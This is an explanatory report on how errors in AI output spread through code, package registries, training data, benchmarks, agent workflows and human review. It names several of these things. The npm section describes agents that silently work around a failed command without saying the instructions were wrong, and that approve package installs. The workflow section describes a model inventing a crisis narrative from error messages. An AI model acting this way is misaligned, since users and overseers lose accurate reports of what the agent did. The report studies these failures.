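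The team's count can miss many cases, as OpenClaw shows. The project has more than 300 security advisories and relies heavily on vibe coding, but its developers have removed most traces of AI tools. The team could confirm only about 20 cases there, Hanqing Zhao said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Based on projects like this, he estimates that the true number across open-source software is five to ten times the team's count, or roughly 400 to 700. This is an informed guess. If OpenClaw's developers are unusually thorough at removing traces, applying a similar multiplier to other projects would give too high a figure.

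Georgia Tech SSLab's description of the project calls its numbers "a strict lower bound". That is nearly right, but a strict lower bound can't include false positives, and the lab acknowledges in the same description that the results may contain errors. The marks also don't prove authorship, because anyone can type a co-author line. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), which searched for similar marks in other projects' histories, treats each one as a declaration for this reason. The true total is still very likely well above 78, since missing traces seem to be a far bigger problem than false ones.

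The marks also distort comparisons between tools. Claude Code appears most often in the count, but it always signs its commits, while Copilot's suggestions inside an editor leave no mark. A company could make its tool look safe in a count like this by stopping it from signing commits.

The monthly number of cases has risen quickly. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, an April 2026 article, uses a slightly lower total of 74. About 18 of those cases are from seven months of 2025 and 56 are from the first three months of 2026, including 35 in March. This rise doesn't show that AI code has become more dangerous per line, because part of it must come from the growing amount of AI code. A burst of attention to one project can also raise the total a lot, as OpenClaw alone accounts for about 20 of the 74 cases.

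Hanqing Zhao also points out in the article that when millions of developers use the same models, the same bugs turn up in different projects. These errors arise independently rather than through copying, but they help attackers in a similar way, because a method that works against one project may work against many. They are harder for defenders to trace than errors in copied code. Defenders can follow the copies to warn other users, but projects that got the same bug separately from the same model have no connection to each other.

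### A package that never existed

Programmers rarely write all their own code. They use packages, ready-made pieces of software that anyone can download from a public registry. The main registry for JavaScript is npm, and a single command, npx, can download and run a package from it. If a model invents a package name, the command looks just like one with a real name.

The best-documented case is react-codeshift, a package that did not exist, although more than 200 repositories contained instructions to run it. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, found the name while looking for commands that refer to packages nobody had published. His *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* recounts the search, which began in July 2025 with the documentation on npm and extended to GitHub in December.

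The name react-codeshift is a plausible blend of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. The first makes automatic changes to JavaScript code, and the second does the same for programs that use React, a popular toolkit for building web pages. Anyone who knew both could easily believe that react-codeshift was real too. The commands also named particular files inside the package, with the kind of path that the real tools use.

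Eriksen traced the name to a commit of 17 October 2025 in the repository wshobson/agents. The commit added 47 "skills", which are text files with instructions for an AI agent on how to do a particular job. A language model wrote all 47 and, as far as he could tell, no person reviewed them. At least two included instructions to run react-codeshift.

By the middle of January 2026, about three months later, 237 repositories contained the name. Most had come from forks, which are complete copies of a repository that a user can make with one click. About 100 of those forks kept the file in the same place. One user copied the file into more than 30 of their own repositories. A few people moved it to different folders, one translated it into Japanese, and another replaced npx with a rival command but kept the invented name.

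This is propagation in the sense used here, rather than 237 independent mistakes. Two models might well blend the same pair of names by chance, but they would be unlikely to put the result in the same file and folder, with the same surrounding text. The translation and the changed command are especially informative because whoever made them had presumably worked on the text around the name and still left it in place.

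However, fewer people relied on it than the figure of 237 suggests, because anyone who forks a repository copies every file in it, including those they never open. Eriksen describes the spread as shallow, with no major or popular projects among the copies. In the simple model of reuse, k is high but few of the copies have any effect.

The download figures are better evidence of actual use. On 14 January 2026 Eriksen registered the name himself and published an empty package under it. A new package with no users normally gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, because automatic services copy and scan everything new, and then none. This one got about 74 on the first day and then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five. Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents following the skill files. That is the most likely explanation, but a person could also have pasted in the command, and one user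 trying repeatedly could account for several of the 12.

Until that day, anyone who ran the command would have got a message that the package could not be found. But copying a file doesn't run the commands in it, so the people who spread the name had no reason to see the message. An agent that did see it could try another method and finish the job without telling anyone that the instructions were wrong.

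An undefined name inside a program is a similar mistake with a smaller risk. When Devin referred to a value that nobody had defined, the program crashed, and no stranger could supply the missing value. But registries generally give an unused package name to the first person who claims it, and that person then decides what runs on the computer of everyone who follows the instruction. If that person is malicious, the invented name becomes a security breach, and users no longer see the message that might have warned them. The npx command asks for permission before it installs something new, but Eriksen says that agents agree, as most people would.

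Nobody was harmed, because Eriksen claimed the name first and left the package empty. His placeholder keeps others from using the name, but each copy of the instructions will keep sending agents to the wrong tool until somebody corrects it.

The case also shows that a check can stop working. Before 14 January, looking up react-codeshift in the registry would have exposed the mistake, however many repositories mentioned it. Since then, that search has returned a package, and hundreds of files on GitHub recommend it. Eriksen advises people to confirm who published a package as well as whether it exists. He also wants developers to review skill files as carefully as code, because they look like documentation that a human reader can question, but an agent runs the commands in them.

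## Errors that enter datasets and benchmark results

An error in a dataset can affect every model trained on it. Benchmarks are standard tests for comparing AI systems, and an error in one can mislead everyone who picks a system by its score.

Discussions of bad data often confuse three problems. A dataset may contain a specific false item, such as a meaningless technical term. A model that learns from other models' output may produce less varied output, even if every sentence it learns from is true. A benchmark may measure something wrongly, in which case the scores are wrong but the systems may be fine. People can search for a false item once they know about it, but a loss of variety shows up only in statistics, and a wrong score is usually found only when somebody recalculates it.

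### A microscope that does not exist

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a nonsense phrase. Scanning electron microscopy is a standard way to make images of very small structures, while "vegetative" describes plants or growing cells. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) reports that Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase in April 2025. According to Retraction Watch (2025), a Russian chemist who writes under a pseudonym had pointed it out on PubPeer in November 2022.

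The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" seems to have arisen twice without a chatbot's involvement. In a 1959 article in *Bacteriological Reviews*, which then printed its articles in two columns, "vegetative" appears in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, so software that reads straight across the page joins them. Snoswell and colleagues attribute the phrase to faulty scans of two papers from the 1950s.

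The other origin is probably a translation error. The Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot, and two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 used the phrase in English captions and abstracts. Commenters on the Language Hat blog post *Vegetative Electron Microscopy* noticed that many of the papers print "SEM", the usual abbreviation for scanning electron microscopy, beside the phrase. Those authors evidently meant "scanning".

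To test whether language models had learned the phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave several of them snippets of the 1950s papers to continue. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consistently produced the nonsense phrase. The older GPT-2 and BERT did not, but the later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it. For one snippet, the 17 most likely continuations from a version of GPT-3.5 all produced the phrase.

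They then compared what developers had disclosed about the models' training data and concluded that the most likely source was Common Crawl, a huge collection of web text. According to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real — it’s not*, they could do this only because OpenAI had named Common Crawl in its GPT-3 paper.

The links in this chain vary a good deal in strength:

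| Link | Evidence | Shown or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning software joined two columns | The layout of the original pages | Shown |
| A mistranslation put the phrase into the 2017 and 2019 papers | Similar Farsi words, Iranian papers | Inferred, with good support |
| Models can produce the phrase | Completion tests | Shown |
| They learned it from training data | GPT-3 produced it and older models did not | Inferred |
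| The data came from Common Crawl | OpenAI's description of GPT-3 | Inferred, with less support |
| Models put it into later papers | The phrase became more frequent in the 2020s | Inferred |

A model's ability to complete a passage does not prove that the passage was in its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) removed from a training set the passages that a model could complete, then trained new models from scratch. In many cases, the new models could still complete the removed passages. A model may therefore reproduce a text after training on only copies or near-copies of it. The comparison with GPT-2 is also inconclusive. GPT-3 is far larger, and larger models memorize more, so the phrase could have been in GPT-2's training data without GPT-2 memorizing it.

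The last link matters most for the spread of errors and has the least support. The test prompts came from old bacteriology papers, so the results show what a model does when given the phrase's original surroundings. Somebody writing about catalysts or wastewater would give the model quite different text. Snoswell and colleagues present no draft or chat log in which a model put the phrase into one of the 22 papers. Some authors could have copied it from one another or made the same translation error. The 2017 and 2019 papers, at least, appeared before GPT-3 existed.

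When the phrase appeared in a 2024 article, Elsevier at first defended it. According to Retraction Watch, the journal's editor-in-chief accepted it as shorthand for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the material in question was cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction.

Developers could easily filter out this one phrase, but a simple filter would also remove articles explaining that the phrase is nonsense, and it would miss similar phrases that nobody has noticed.

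### Machine translation in small Wikipedias

AI-written text has entered some shared resources, such as Wikipedia, in much larger amounts. *WETBench* (2025), which introduces a test for detecting machine-written text on Wikipedia, notes that developers often include the site in training data. Wikipedia has editions in more than 340 languages, and some have very few human writers.

Volunteers working on four African-language editions of Wikipedia estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*. The magazine also examined the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated passages.

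Wikipedia's language committee agreed to close the Greenlandic edition because it was doing so badly. About 60,000 people speak Greenlandic, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, according to Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Machine translation, at first by experimental programs and later by tools such as Google Translate, had often produced nonsense.

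A fluent speaker would notice many of these errors at once. But someone who downloads hundreds of editions to train a model can't read most of them, and a page of broken Greenlandic has the same format as a page of good Greenlandic, so they can reuse the text without noticing the errors.

*Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) checked 889 Wikipedia articles from many language editions for machine involvement, looking for those made with Wikipedia's translation tool and those created or mostly edited by accounts with names ending in "bot". It flagged 41.5% of the Swahili articles (44 of 106), 15% of the Hindi ones and at most 7% in most European editions. A flagged article isn't necessarily wrong, because a person may have corrected the translation, and many bots only fill in templates. The method also misses text pasted in from a chatbot.

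In the same study, the researchers checked whether the machine-made articles distorted their findings on how differently the language editions describe the same subjects. When they left out the flagged articles, the average figure for religion changed only from 0.034 to 0.032. Machine-made text may therefore have little effect on one use of a dataset, even if it would harm another, such as teaching a model Swahili grammar.

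These figures show that a source of training data contains unreliable text. Some models have very likely learned from it, but the counts alone don't show how much. They also don't show any particular mistranslation passing from a Wikipedia article into a model's output.

### When models learn from their own output

"Model collapse", the gradual loss of variety that can happen when each model learns from the previous model's output, is a separate problem from faulty sentences. Shumailov and colleagues made the idea famous in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a new dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth round, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture by listing jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

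Rare information disappears first. If one sentence in 10,000 mentions an unusual bird, a sample of 5,000 sentences will probably contain no mention of it. A model trained only on a sample with no mention of the bird can't learn about it, and neither can later models trained only on that model's output.

A normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, shows the process in its simplest form. Suppose a program draws n numbers from such a curve and fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. It then draws the next n numbers from the fitted curve and starts again. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. The numbers lie slightly closer to that mean than to the true one, so the variance comes out a little too small, by a factor of 1 − 1/n on average. After t rounds, the expected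 variance is

(1 − 1/n)^t × (original variance)

With n = 100, each round removes only 1% of the expected variance, but after 100 rounds about 37% of the original is left, since 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37. Most runs keep less than this, because a few that keep much more pull up the average. The median run keeps about 13%.

Statisticians often divide by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance constant but doesn't prevent the collapse. In the median run, the variance still falls to about 36% of its starting value after 100 rounds, because random losses build up.

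This example assumes that every round discards all earlier data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues challenged that assumption in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They compared replacing the data in each round with keeping the original data and adding the new output to it. For linear regression, a simple statistical model, they proved that the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if the data are replaced, but never exceeds about 1.64 times the first model's error if the data accumulate. They found the same contrast in experiments with language and image models.

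The bell curve behaves in much the same way. If the program keeps every earlier number and adds 100 new ones each time, round k multiplies the expected variance by

1 − 1/(100k²)

Each new batch is a smaller part of the whole, so the losses shrink quickly, and the variance never falls below about 98% of the original.

Shumailov and colleagues had already found that the model got only slightly worse when they kept 10% of the original text in each round. Their main result is sound for a closed loop, but people often cite it as a forecast for the whole internet, where human writing from before 2022 still exists and developers can keep training on it.

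The reply has limits too. The proof assumes that developers train on everything they have accumulated. A developer who can do only a fixed amount of training has to take a sample, and human text will make up a smaller share of that sample as AI text accumulates. The bound is also a multiple of the first model's error, which may already be large for a language with little human writing online.

Snoswell and colleagues note that many developers won't say exactly what they train on, so it is hard to tell which condition holds in practice. The available evidence suggests that the answer depends on the language. Among the articles that *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* covers, machine-made ones are a small minority in most large European Wikipedias, so models for those languages probably have plenty of human text to learn from. The four African-language editions are much closer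 to the bad case, since around half of their articles may be uncorrected machine translation.

The leading models have also kept improving while AI text has spread across the web, and the lowest hallucination rates fell sharply in the year to November 2026. That is good evidence against a general collapse so far. The evidence is weaker for rare subjects and small languages, which count for little in an average score.

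Developers who keep the original data protect variety, but they also keep any mistakes in it, such as nonsense phrases.

### Machine text in the tests themselves

A benchmark that contains AI text can also give misleading scores. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) describes a simulation with Flores, a set of Wikipedia sentences in many languages used to test translation programs. The researchers replaced the non-English sentences with translations by a language model, then tested three families of translation programs on the altered set. Most scores went up, and the programs' ranking could change.

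The programs had not improved. Such tests give a translation a higher score the more it resembles the reference sentence, and machine translations probably resemble one another more than they resemble human ones. The researchers made the substitution themselves, so the result shows what contamination could do to Flores rather than what has happened to it.

### Wrong scores on agent leaderboards

Faulty measurements have affected real rankings of AI agents. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) recalculated parts of two public leaderboards from files their maintainers had released and found four errors without rerunning any agents. The leaderboards were the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), whose creators had argued for more rigorous testing of agents, and τ²-bench, which tests agents on customer service.

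The most striking error made a general-purpose agent look much worse than it was. In HAL's airline test, an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer. HAL ran nine models in both Tool-Calling, a setup written for this test, and Generalist, a general-purpose one. On the 41 tasks that involved the airline's database, Generalist scored 13 percentage points lower than Tool-Calling. Readers of the table could reasonably have concluded that general-purpose agents are less accurate.

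But the grading program ran only if the conversation formally ended, for instance when the agent handed the customer to a human colleague or the simulated customer sent a stop signal. Generalist often sent a closing message and quit without waiting for an answer, and HAL then stored the ungraded attempt as a failure. The grader had run on 98% of Tool-Calling's attempts and only 51% of Generalist's.

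When Liu graded the rest by the test's own rules, Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43 and the overall gap closed. Most of the gain came from tasks where the right outcome was to leave the database unchanged, so an agent could pass some of them by doing nothing. That makes 0.43 a doubtful measure of skill, but Tool-Calling had already benefited from the same rule. On tasks that required a change, Generalist's accuracy still rose from 0.28 to 0.33. Liu found 23 attempts in which it had made the required change but received a zero.

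The correction has less effect on comparisons within individual models. Generalist trailed for eight of the nine models before the correction and for seven after it. Some of the remaining gaps are too small to mean much, since each is based on one or two runs.

HAL's cost column was also wrong for some runs, because the software that logs an agent's activity sometimes recorded one model call at two levels and HAL added up both. The reported usage was exactly double the real figure in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. Because only some costs doubled, certain agents looked more expensive relative to others than they were, which could distort the ranking by cost. The table listed one run of 50 airline tasks at $149.98 when it had cost $74.99, and both prices are believable.

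The third error was in HAL's records of what the agents did. To check an attempt, the grader carried out the correct actions, and the program saved them in the same list as the agent's own. Liu found such actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, yet the record contained the complete correct solution. A researcher who trained a model on these records would be training it partly on the grader's answers while believing they were an agent's work.

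The fourth error was in the τ²-bench command that rescores old attempts with newer grading code. The command checked for one particular agent name to decide how to rebuild the test. Four telecom files came from a closely related agent with a different name, so the command rebuilt the test without the customer's tools, and every step that needed those tools failed. The command printed warnings about the individual steps but still produced a final score with no sign of the failures.

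The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, with one dropping from 0.99 to an incorrect 0.17. A similar file with the expected name kept its old score, which suggests that the name check caused the error. Liu does not report that anybody published the faulty results, so there is no evidence that this software error spread.

Even a correct change to a benchmark's grading code can change how models rank. When τ²-bench's maintainers fixed problems in their banking test, one model moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth. They announced the fixes and published the scores from before and after. They also changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks in their airline test, but did not warn that old and new scores were no longer comparable. Regrading the 800 attempts in four older files by the new criteria changed 77 results and reversed the order of two models.

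Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026. Within five weeks, the maintainers had confirmed all of them and added notes to the leaderboard. But on 3 November the table still showed the old costs and scores, and the proposed fix for the telecom problem was still waiting for approval. Even after the code is repaired, someone would have to recalculate the published scores, because the maintainers calculated them only once and have since archived the project.

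It is unclear how many people relied on the wrong figures. HAL's team had removed duplicate log entries when preparing transcripts for another analysis, but the cost column still included them. Liu notes that in October 2026, a survey from the same group cited HAL's standardized cost reporting as an example of shared infrastructure. That citation refers to the system in general and doesn't show that anybody chose an agent because of a doubled price.

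The errors don't change which generation of models is stronger, so the tables are still usable as rough guides. The errors matter more to someone choosing between two ways of running the same model, because a 13-point difference could decide which one they pick. If HAL had printed "51% graded" beside Generalist's score, readers would have had reason to doubt it.

Liu's audit also contained an error. The first version counted an attempt as graded only if the grader's actions came at the end of the record, so it missed 73 attempts where those actions appeared in the middle. Liu published corrected figures in November, two months after the original report.

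## Errors passed from step to step in automated workflows

In an automated workflow, the next step can use a faulty result within seconds, before anyone has read it, whereas people may take months to reuse a faulty dataset.

An agent works in a loop. The model chooses a tool, such as a database query, and the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to a running record. The model then reads the record before choosing its next action. The record holds the user's request, the tools' results and the model's own earlier guesses, all as text. When several agents work together, one agent's message becomes part of another's record. Messages are usually shorter than the work they describe, and doubts are easy to leave out. "The search returned nothing, perhaps because it timed out" can become "there are no matching records", and an agent that receives only the second sentence has no reason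 to search again.

### From an error message to an invented crisis

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes 22 silent failures in a personal assistant that Wu built and runs. The assistant has about 40 scheduled jobs, some of which use language models to write digests for the user. One digest reported a crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that had never happened. Wu traced it back step by step:

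1. The assistant collected some text that contained a malformed character.
2. The character made a program stop partway through writing a request to a language model. The request went out incomplete, and the receiving software rejected it with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
3. A logging function wrote its messages to the same channel that the next step read as data. A store meant for findings from the user's notes filled up with error messages.
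4. Another request asked a model to find themes across the findings. The model received the error messages and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis".
5. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

At step 3, the failure was still visible in plain words to anyone who opened the store. It disappeared at step 4 because the prompt asked for themes and the model produced some. Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible". The most important repair used a single operator in a script to send the log messages to a separate channel.

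In another incident, the software saved a system alert in the chat history as an ordinary message from the assistant. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model told them to give a program full access to the computer's disk.

For months, 67 of the assistant's safeguard checks tested nothing but were recorded as passing. The checking program looked for each check's code in a field with a particular name, but these checks stored their code under a different name. In place of each one, the program ran an empty instruction, which can't fail, and recorded a pass. Wu discovered the problem only when a new check still passed after Wu deliberately broke the thing it was supposed to protect.

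About 70% of the silent failures were found when a person read the output and noticed something odd. The system's 4,286 automated tests caught almost none, which is expected because Wu included only failures that had got past the automated checks. The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days, and the list leaves out any that nobody has noticed yet. These figures come from one system with an unusually attentive owner, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. The individual chains are better evidence because Wu has published a full account of each.

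### Planted errors in shopping workflows

To measure how often agents recover from an error, researchers need to know where the error is. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took nine e-commerce workflows from a company's internal platform, including ones that recommend products and summarize live sales broadcasts. They ran each workflow, cut off its record at a chosen point, changed one value there and let an agent continue. The wrong value might be a similar but different item, an overly broad category or a number from a neighbouring range.

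They did this at 167 points and made three versions of each. One version kept the correct value, one had the plausible wrong value, and one had a visible failure such as an error message. In every case the agent could call the original tool again, and the tool would return the right value. Ten models took the test:

| What the agent found in the record | Noticed a problem | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
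| Correct value | – | 72–83% |
| Visible failure | 47–59% | 51–56% |
| Plausible wrong value | 21–34% | 28–40% |

Silent errors cut the agent's success rate roughly in half. More than half of that drop also occurs when the failure is visible, because the agent has no usable value until it gets a new one. The rest comes from the error being silent.

Agents seldom tried the easy fix of calling the original tool again. They did so in only 147 of 1,575 runs with a silent error, or about 9%. Among the runs where the agent noticed a problem, 66% succeeded if it made that call and 39% if it didn't. Agents that recovered the right value could still give a wrong answer. One agent recovered the correct start and end times of a broadcast and used them to fetch the viewers' comments, but then replaced those times with a ten-minute window of its own and picked the wrong comment as the last one.

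Wrong categories did the most damage. Agents noticed them in 10% to 12% of runs and completed the task in 14% to 20%. When the error was a similar but different item, they completed it about half the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noticing a wrong category requires comparing it with everything else known about the user.

In one case, the researchers changed the category of an article the user had read from finance and stocks to pets and cats. The agent, which had to decide whether finance or pets suited the user better, took the article and the long time the user had spent on it as strong evidence of an interest in pets. It then looked at summaries of videos the user had watched and treated the absence of finance as confirmation, although the videos weren't about pets either. Its final answer recommended canned cat food and litter boxes.

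Agents noticed errors near the start of a workflow more often than later ones, but they completed fewer of the tasks with early errors, probably because the wrong value could affect more of the remaining steps. Only 39 of the 167 errors came later, so this pattern is less certain.

The success rates in the table are probably too low. A language model judged the answers, and in a review of 100 runs, a majority of the human reviewers accepted 89 answers, while the model had accepted 69. The comparison between versions is more reliable because the model judged all three by the same standard. Models newer than those tested, which included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, may also do better. The researchers planted the errors, so the experiment can't show how often real tools return wrong values.

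Zhang and colleagues told three models to treat every tool result as potentially unreliable and consider whether to verify it before use. All three noticed more errors and repeated more queries, but final success improved only modestly for two of them and not at all for Claude Opus 4.8.

### Scientific tools that return part of the answer

Repeating a query helps only if the tool can return the right value. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) examines faults that would persist on a second try, using an audit of tools in ToolUniverse, a collection that connects AI agents to scientific databases and programs. An agent normally reaches a database through the database's interface for programs, called an API, and a wrapper that lets the agent use the API. Either can drop information that a person would see on the database's website. For example, if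 an API returns only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, the agent may describe them as "the records" without mentioning that the set is incomplete.

The researchers had a language model look for likely faults in each tool's documentation and turn them into test questions. They checked 198 test cases from 15 tools by hand and confirmed 91 failures, including 52 that arose in the API layer and 25 in the wrapper. The API for AMPSphere, a database of molecules that may kill microbes, left out the estimated probability that each molecule does so, although the website shows it.

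In a few cases the agent received the data it needed and misread it. The database ChIP-Atlas scores its results as

score = −10 × log₁₀(Q)

where a smaller Q means that a result is less likely to be a false positive. A score of 20 therefore means Q = 0.01, and a score of 40 means Q = 0.0001. The agent described the score as a general measure of confidence. Someone who relied on that description might think a result with a score of 40 was twice as good as one with 20, when its Q is 100 times smaller.

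The tests targeted suspected faults, so the 91 failures in 198 cases don't mean that scientific tools fail 46% of the time. The agent also ran on a small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. A better model might suspect that a list of exactly 1,000 records is incomplete, but it can't report a probability it never receives. Singh and colleagues noticed that the agent generally mentioned visible problems, such as a refused login, but often failed to mention that results might be cut short. They didn't track what happened to the answers afterward, so the audit doesn't show that a scientist relied on one.

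*OrchestraBench* (2026), a test of how systems of agents handle planted faults, found that agents recovered much better from visible tool failures than from hidden faults. Retrying did not repair the hidden faults.

### Training jobs that succeeded on random data

The errors can also be in the workflow itself. In *Complexity and Scale in AI-Assisted Workflow Management* (2026), Thareja, Safri and colleagues had Claude Code build a large workflow for federated learning, in which several data holders train a shared model without pooling their data. The models learned to detect disease in lung scans and chest X-rays.

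The researchers recorded nine defects during development. Six made a job fail, so an AI debugging tool had error messages and logs to work from. The other three showed no sign of a problem when the workflow ran. In one, a setting never reached the training program. In another, experiments running at the same time shared an output folder.

The third silent defect was the most serious. The training script looked for images in a folder whose name didn't match the one an earlier job had created. It found no images and used random numbers instead. All 1,700 training jobs in the three reported experiments used this random data, and every one finished successfully.

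This error was certainly reused, because each round of training combined the noise-trained models and passed the result to the next, and the researchers included the final accuracy in their reported results. The models did about as well as always guessing the more common answer. That is poor but not unusual for federated learning on varied medical images, so nobody suspected a fault until after the results were out. With the folder name corrected, accuracy on the lung scans was 94% to 95%, close to that of a model trained on the pooled data.

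All three silent defects were fully visible in the source code before anything ran. Two of the six defects that caused failures were only partly visible, because they depended on conditions such as how much disk space a machine had. Reading the code was therefore most useful for finding the silent defects, which running it could not reveal.

The researchers found the folder error by giving the code and a written specification to ten separate sessions of one model. All ten reported that the code broke a rule against using synthetic data, and four traced the problem to the folder name. This is weaker evidence for AI review than it sounds, because the rule described the fault almost exactly and sessions of the same model are not independent reviewers. The rule had been in the specification for weeks, but the error went unnoticed until someone compared the code with it.

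### How the arrangement of agents matters

In a pipeline, each agent works from the previous agent's output, so an early error can affect every later step. A coordinator can instead split the job among several workers and compare their answers, which may expose a mistake that only one of them made. Agents can also share a board, a set of notes that all of them read and update. Any agent can correct a false note, but until one does, all of them may build on it.

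Jarmak cites the MAS-FIRE experiment, in which researchers planted faults in three systems of agents. Systems that could send work back for correction neutralized more than 40% of the faults that made a linear pipeline collapse. The researchers credited a shared pool of messages from which later agents could retrieve what they needed, but they did not test this explanation. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) tests it and finds that a later stage can repair an earlier fault if it can work out the lost information from something else it has.

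How agents are arranged can matter more than which language model they use. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) reports on faults planted in the messages between agents. Switching to a flat arrangement rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs, while switching to a different language model rescued less than 5%.

If the coordinator gives all the workers the same false premise, they may all return the same wrong answer, and comparing their answers would then seem to confirm it. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) tested six arrangements of agents on a question-answering task. In every combination of model and arrangement, accuracy was lower when the error was in the input shared by all the agents than when it was in one agent's input.

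Adding agents also adds handoffs. In a comparison that Jarmak cites, a planner that delegated searches to other agents correctly answered 46% of questions about a codebase, while a simpler search method correctly answered 65%. Information lost in handoffs accounted for 41.8% of the delegating system's failures.

Agents may also have the information they need and not use it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs back to the original error. The first visible symptom typically came five recorded steps later. Most often, an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, which acted on it. In the multi-agent system Magentic-One, 90% of the failed runs contained unused evidence against the error. All of these runs failed, so they can't show how often agents correct such errors in time.

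### When early errors matter little

Most of this evidence comes from planted errors or from runs that had already failed, so it could easily make propagation look more common than it is. *CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) measured propagation among the ordinary mistakes of a working pipeline, which used language models to turn peer reviews of 3,900 machine learning papers into a benchmark for AI reviewers. An early step sorted the reviewers' comments by topic. After that, the pipeline had two paths. One decided who was right when a paper's authors disputed a comment, and the other grouped comments about the same point and decided between reviewers who disagreed.

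Doctoral students checked the results for 50 papers. Measured by word count, comments with a mistake in an earlier step accounted for 15.73% of the final errors on the first path and 3.17% on the second. Most errors therefore arose in the last step.

An early mistake still made a later one more likely. On the first path, the final error rate was 31.41% when the sorting was right and 47.45% when it was wrong. If s is the share of text with a sorting mistake, the overall error rate is

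(1 − s) × 31.41% + s × 47.45%

The sorting was wrong about 11% of the time, which gives an overall error rate of 33.2%. Perfect sorting would have lowered that rate by less than two percentage points, to 31.4%. Even that may overstate the effect of sorting mistakes, because some papers are harder and lead to mistakes at both steps. If the sorting had been wrong half the time, the overall rate would have been about 39%. The figure for the second path deserves little weight, because the students found only two entries there with an earlier mistake.

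Early errors mattered little on the first path because they were fairly rare and the final decision was difficult anyway. It probably also helped that the last step had direct access to the reviewer's comment and the authors' reply, even when the topic label was wrong. In the shopping case, by contrast, the agent had no other sign of what the article was about and never went back to check.

The chance that at least one step goes wrong rises with the number of steps, but some wrong values make no difference to the result. Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge whether each of 167 errors they had planted would change what the workflow recommended or did, and it judged that 21 would not. In a typical harmless case, the error changed an average viewing time, but the workflow's result depended only on whether the time exceeded 60 seconds, and both the correct and wrong values did.

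## Which errors human reviewers miss

People who review AI output often accept a plausible mistake, much as agents do. Whether they catch one depends a lot on what they would have to do to find it. This table runs from the errors that are usually cheapest to find to the most expensive:

| Question | What the reviewer has to do | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Does the thing exist? | Search a catalogue, registry or court database | *Marriage of Twigg*, the invented decision in California's dog case |
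| Are its details right? | Open the source and compare | An article mentions 42 patients, but its source describes 42 abscesses in 40 patients |
| Does it support the claim? | Read the relevant part and understand it | A brief cites a case about private use of company money for a point about managers' incentives |
| Is something missing? | Know what ought to be there | A scientific tool lists molecules that may kill microbes but omits the probability that each one does |
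| Is it right in this context? | Know the purpose and the circumstances | A judge applies the test for one kind of abuse to all four kinds in the statute |

A source can pass one of these tests and fail the next. The case in the third row is real, so anyone who looks it up will find a decision with the right name and date. The order has exceptions, since a detail in a paywalled article can be harder to check than a gap in a standard form. According to UNC Law Library, courts similarly distinguish plain fakes, such as invented cases and quotations, from trickier misstatements of what real cases decided.

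### Why reviewers skip cheap checks

It would be natural to expect reviewers to catch big errors and miss small ones. But size seems to matter less than the cost of checking, whether checking is anybody's job, and how soon a wrong answer shows. A reviewer who weighs only their own time and trouble will make a check if

p·q·L > c

where p is the chance they give to there being an error, q the chance that the check would reveal it, L what they personally would lose by missing it, and c the cost of checking. The harm to people downstream affects the decision only if the reviewer cares about it or has to answer for it.

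As a made-up example, suppose a reviewer thinks one reference in 200 is fake, a search would expose any fake, and missing one would be as bad for them as losing an hour of work. Checking a reference then saves them an average of 60/200 minutes, or 18 seconds, which is less than most searches take. If better models reduce the share of fakes to one in 1,000, each check saves less than four seconds. There would be fewer fakes, but each would be more likely to go unnoticed. Real reviewers don't calculate like this, but they do tend to stop looking for things they never find.

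Some evidence suggests that an error's size has little effect on whether reviewers catch it. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled studies that compared statements in medical publications with the sources they cite. It found that 8.0% of the statements seriously misrepresented their source and 7.8% did so in minor ways. One might expect fewer serious errors in print if reviewers were much better at catching them, though the figures describe mainly published articles, and serious errors may have been more common in the manuscripts. A clearer example is the federated learning project that trained 1,700 times on random numbers, an extremely large error that still produced a believable accuracy.

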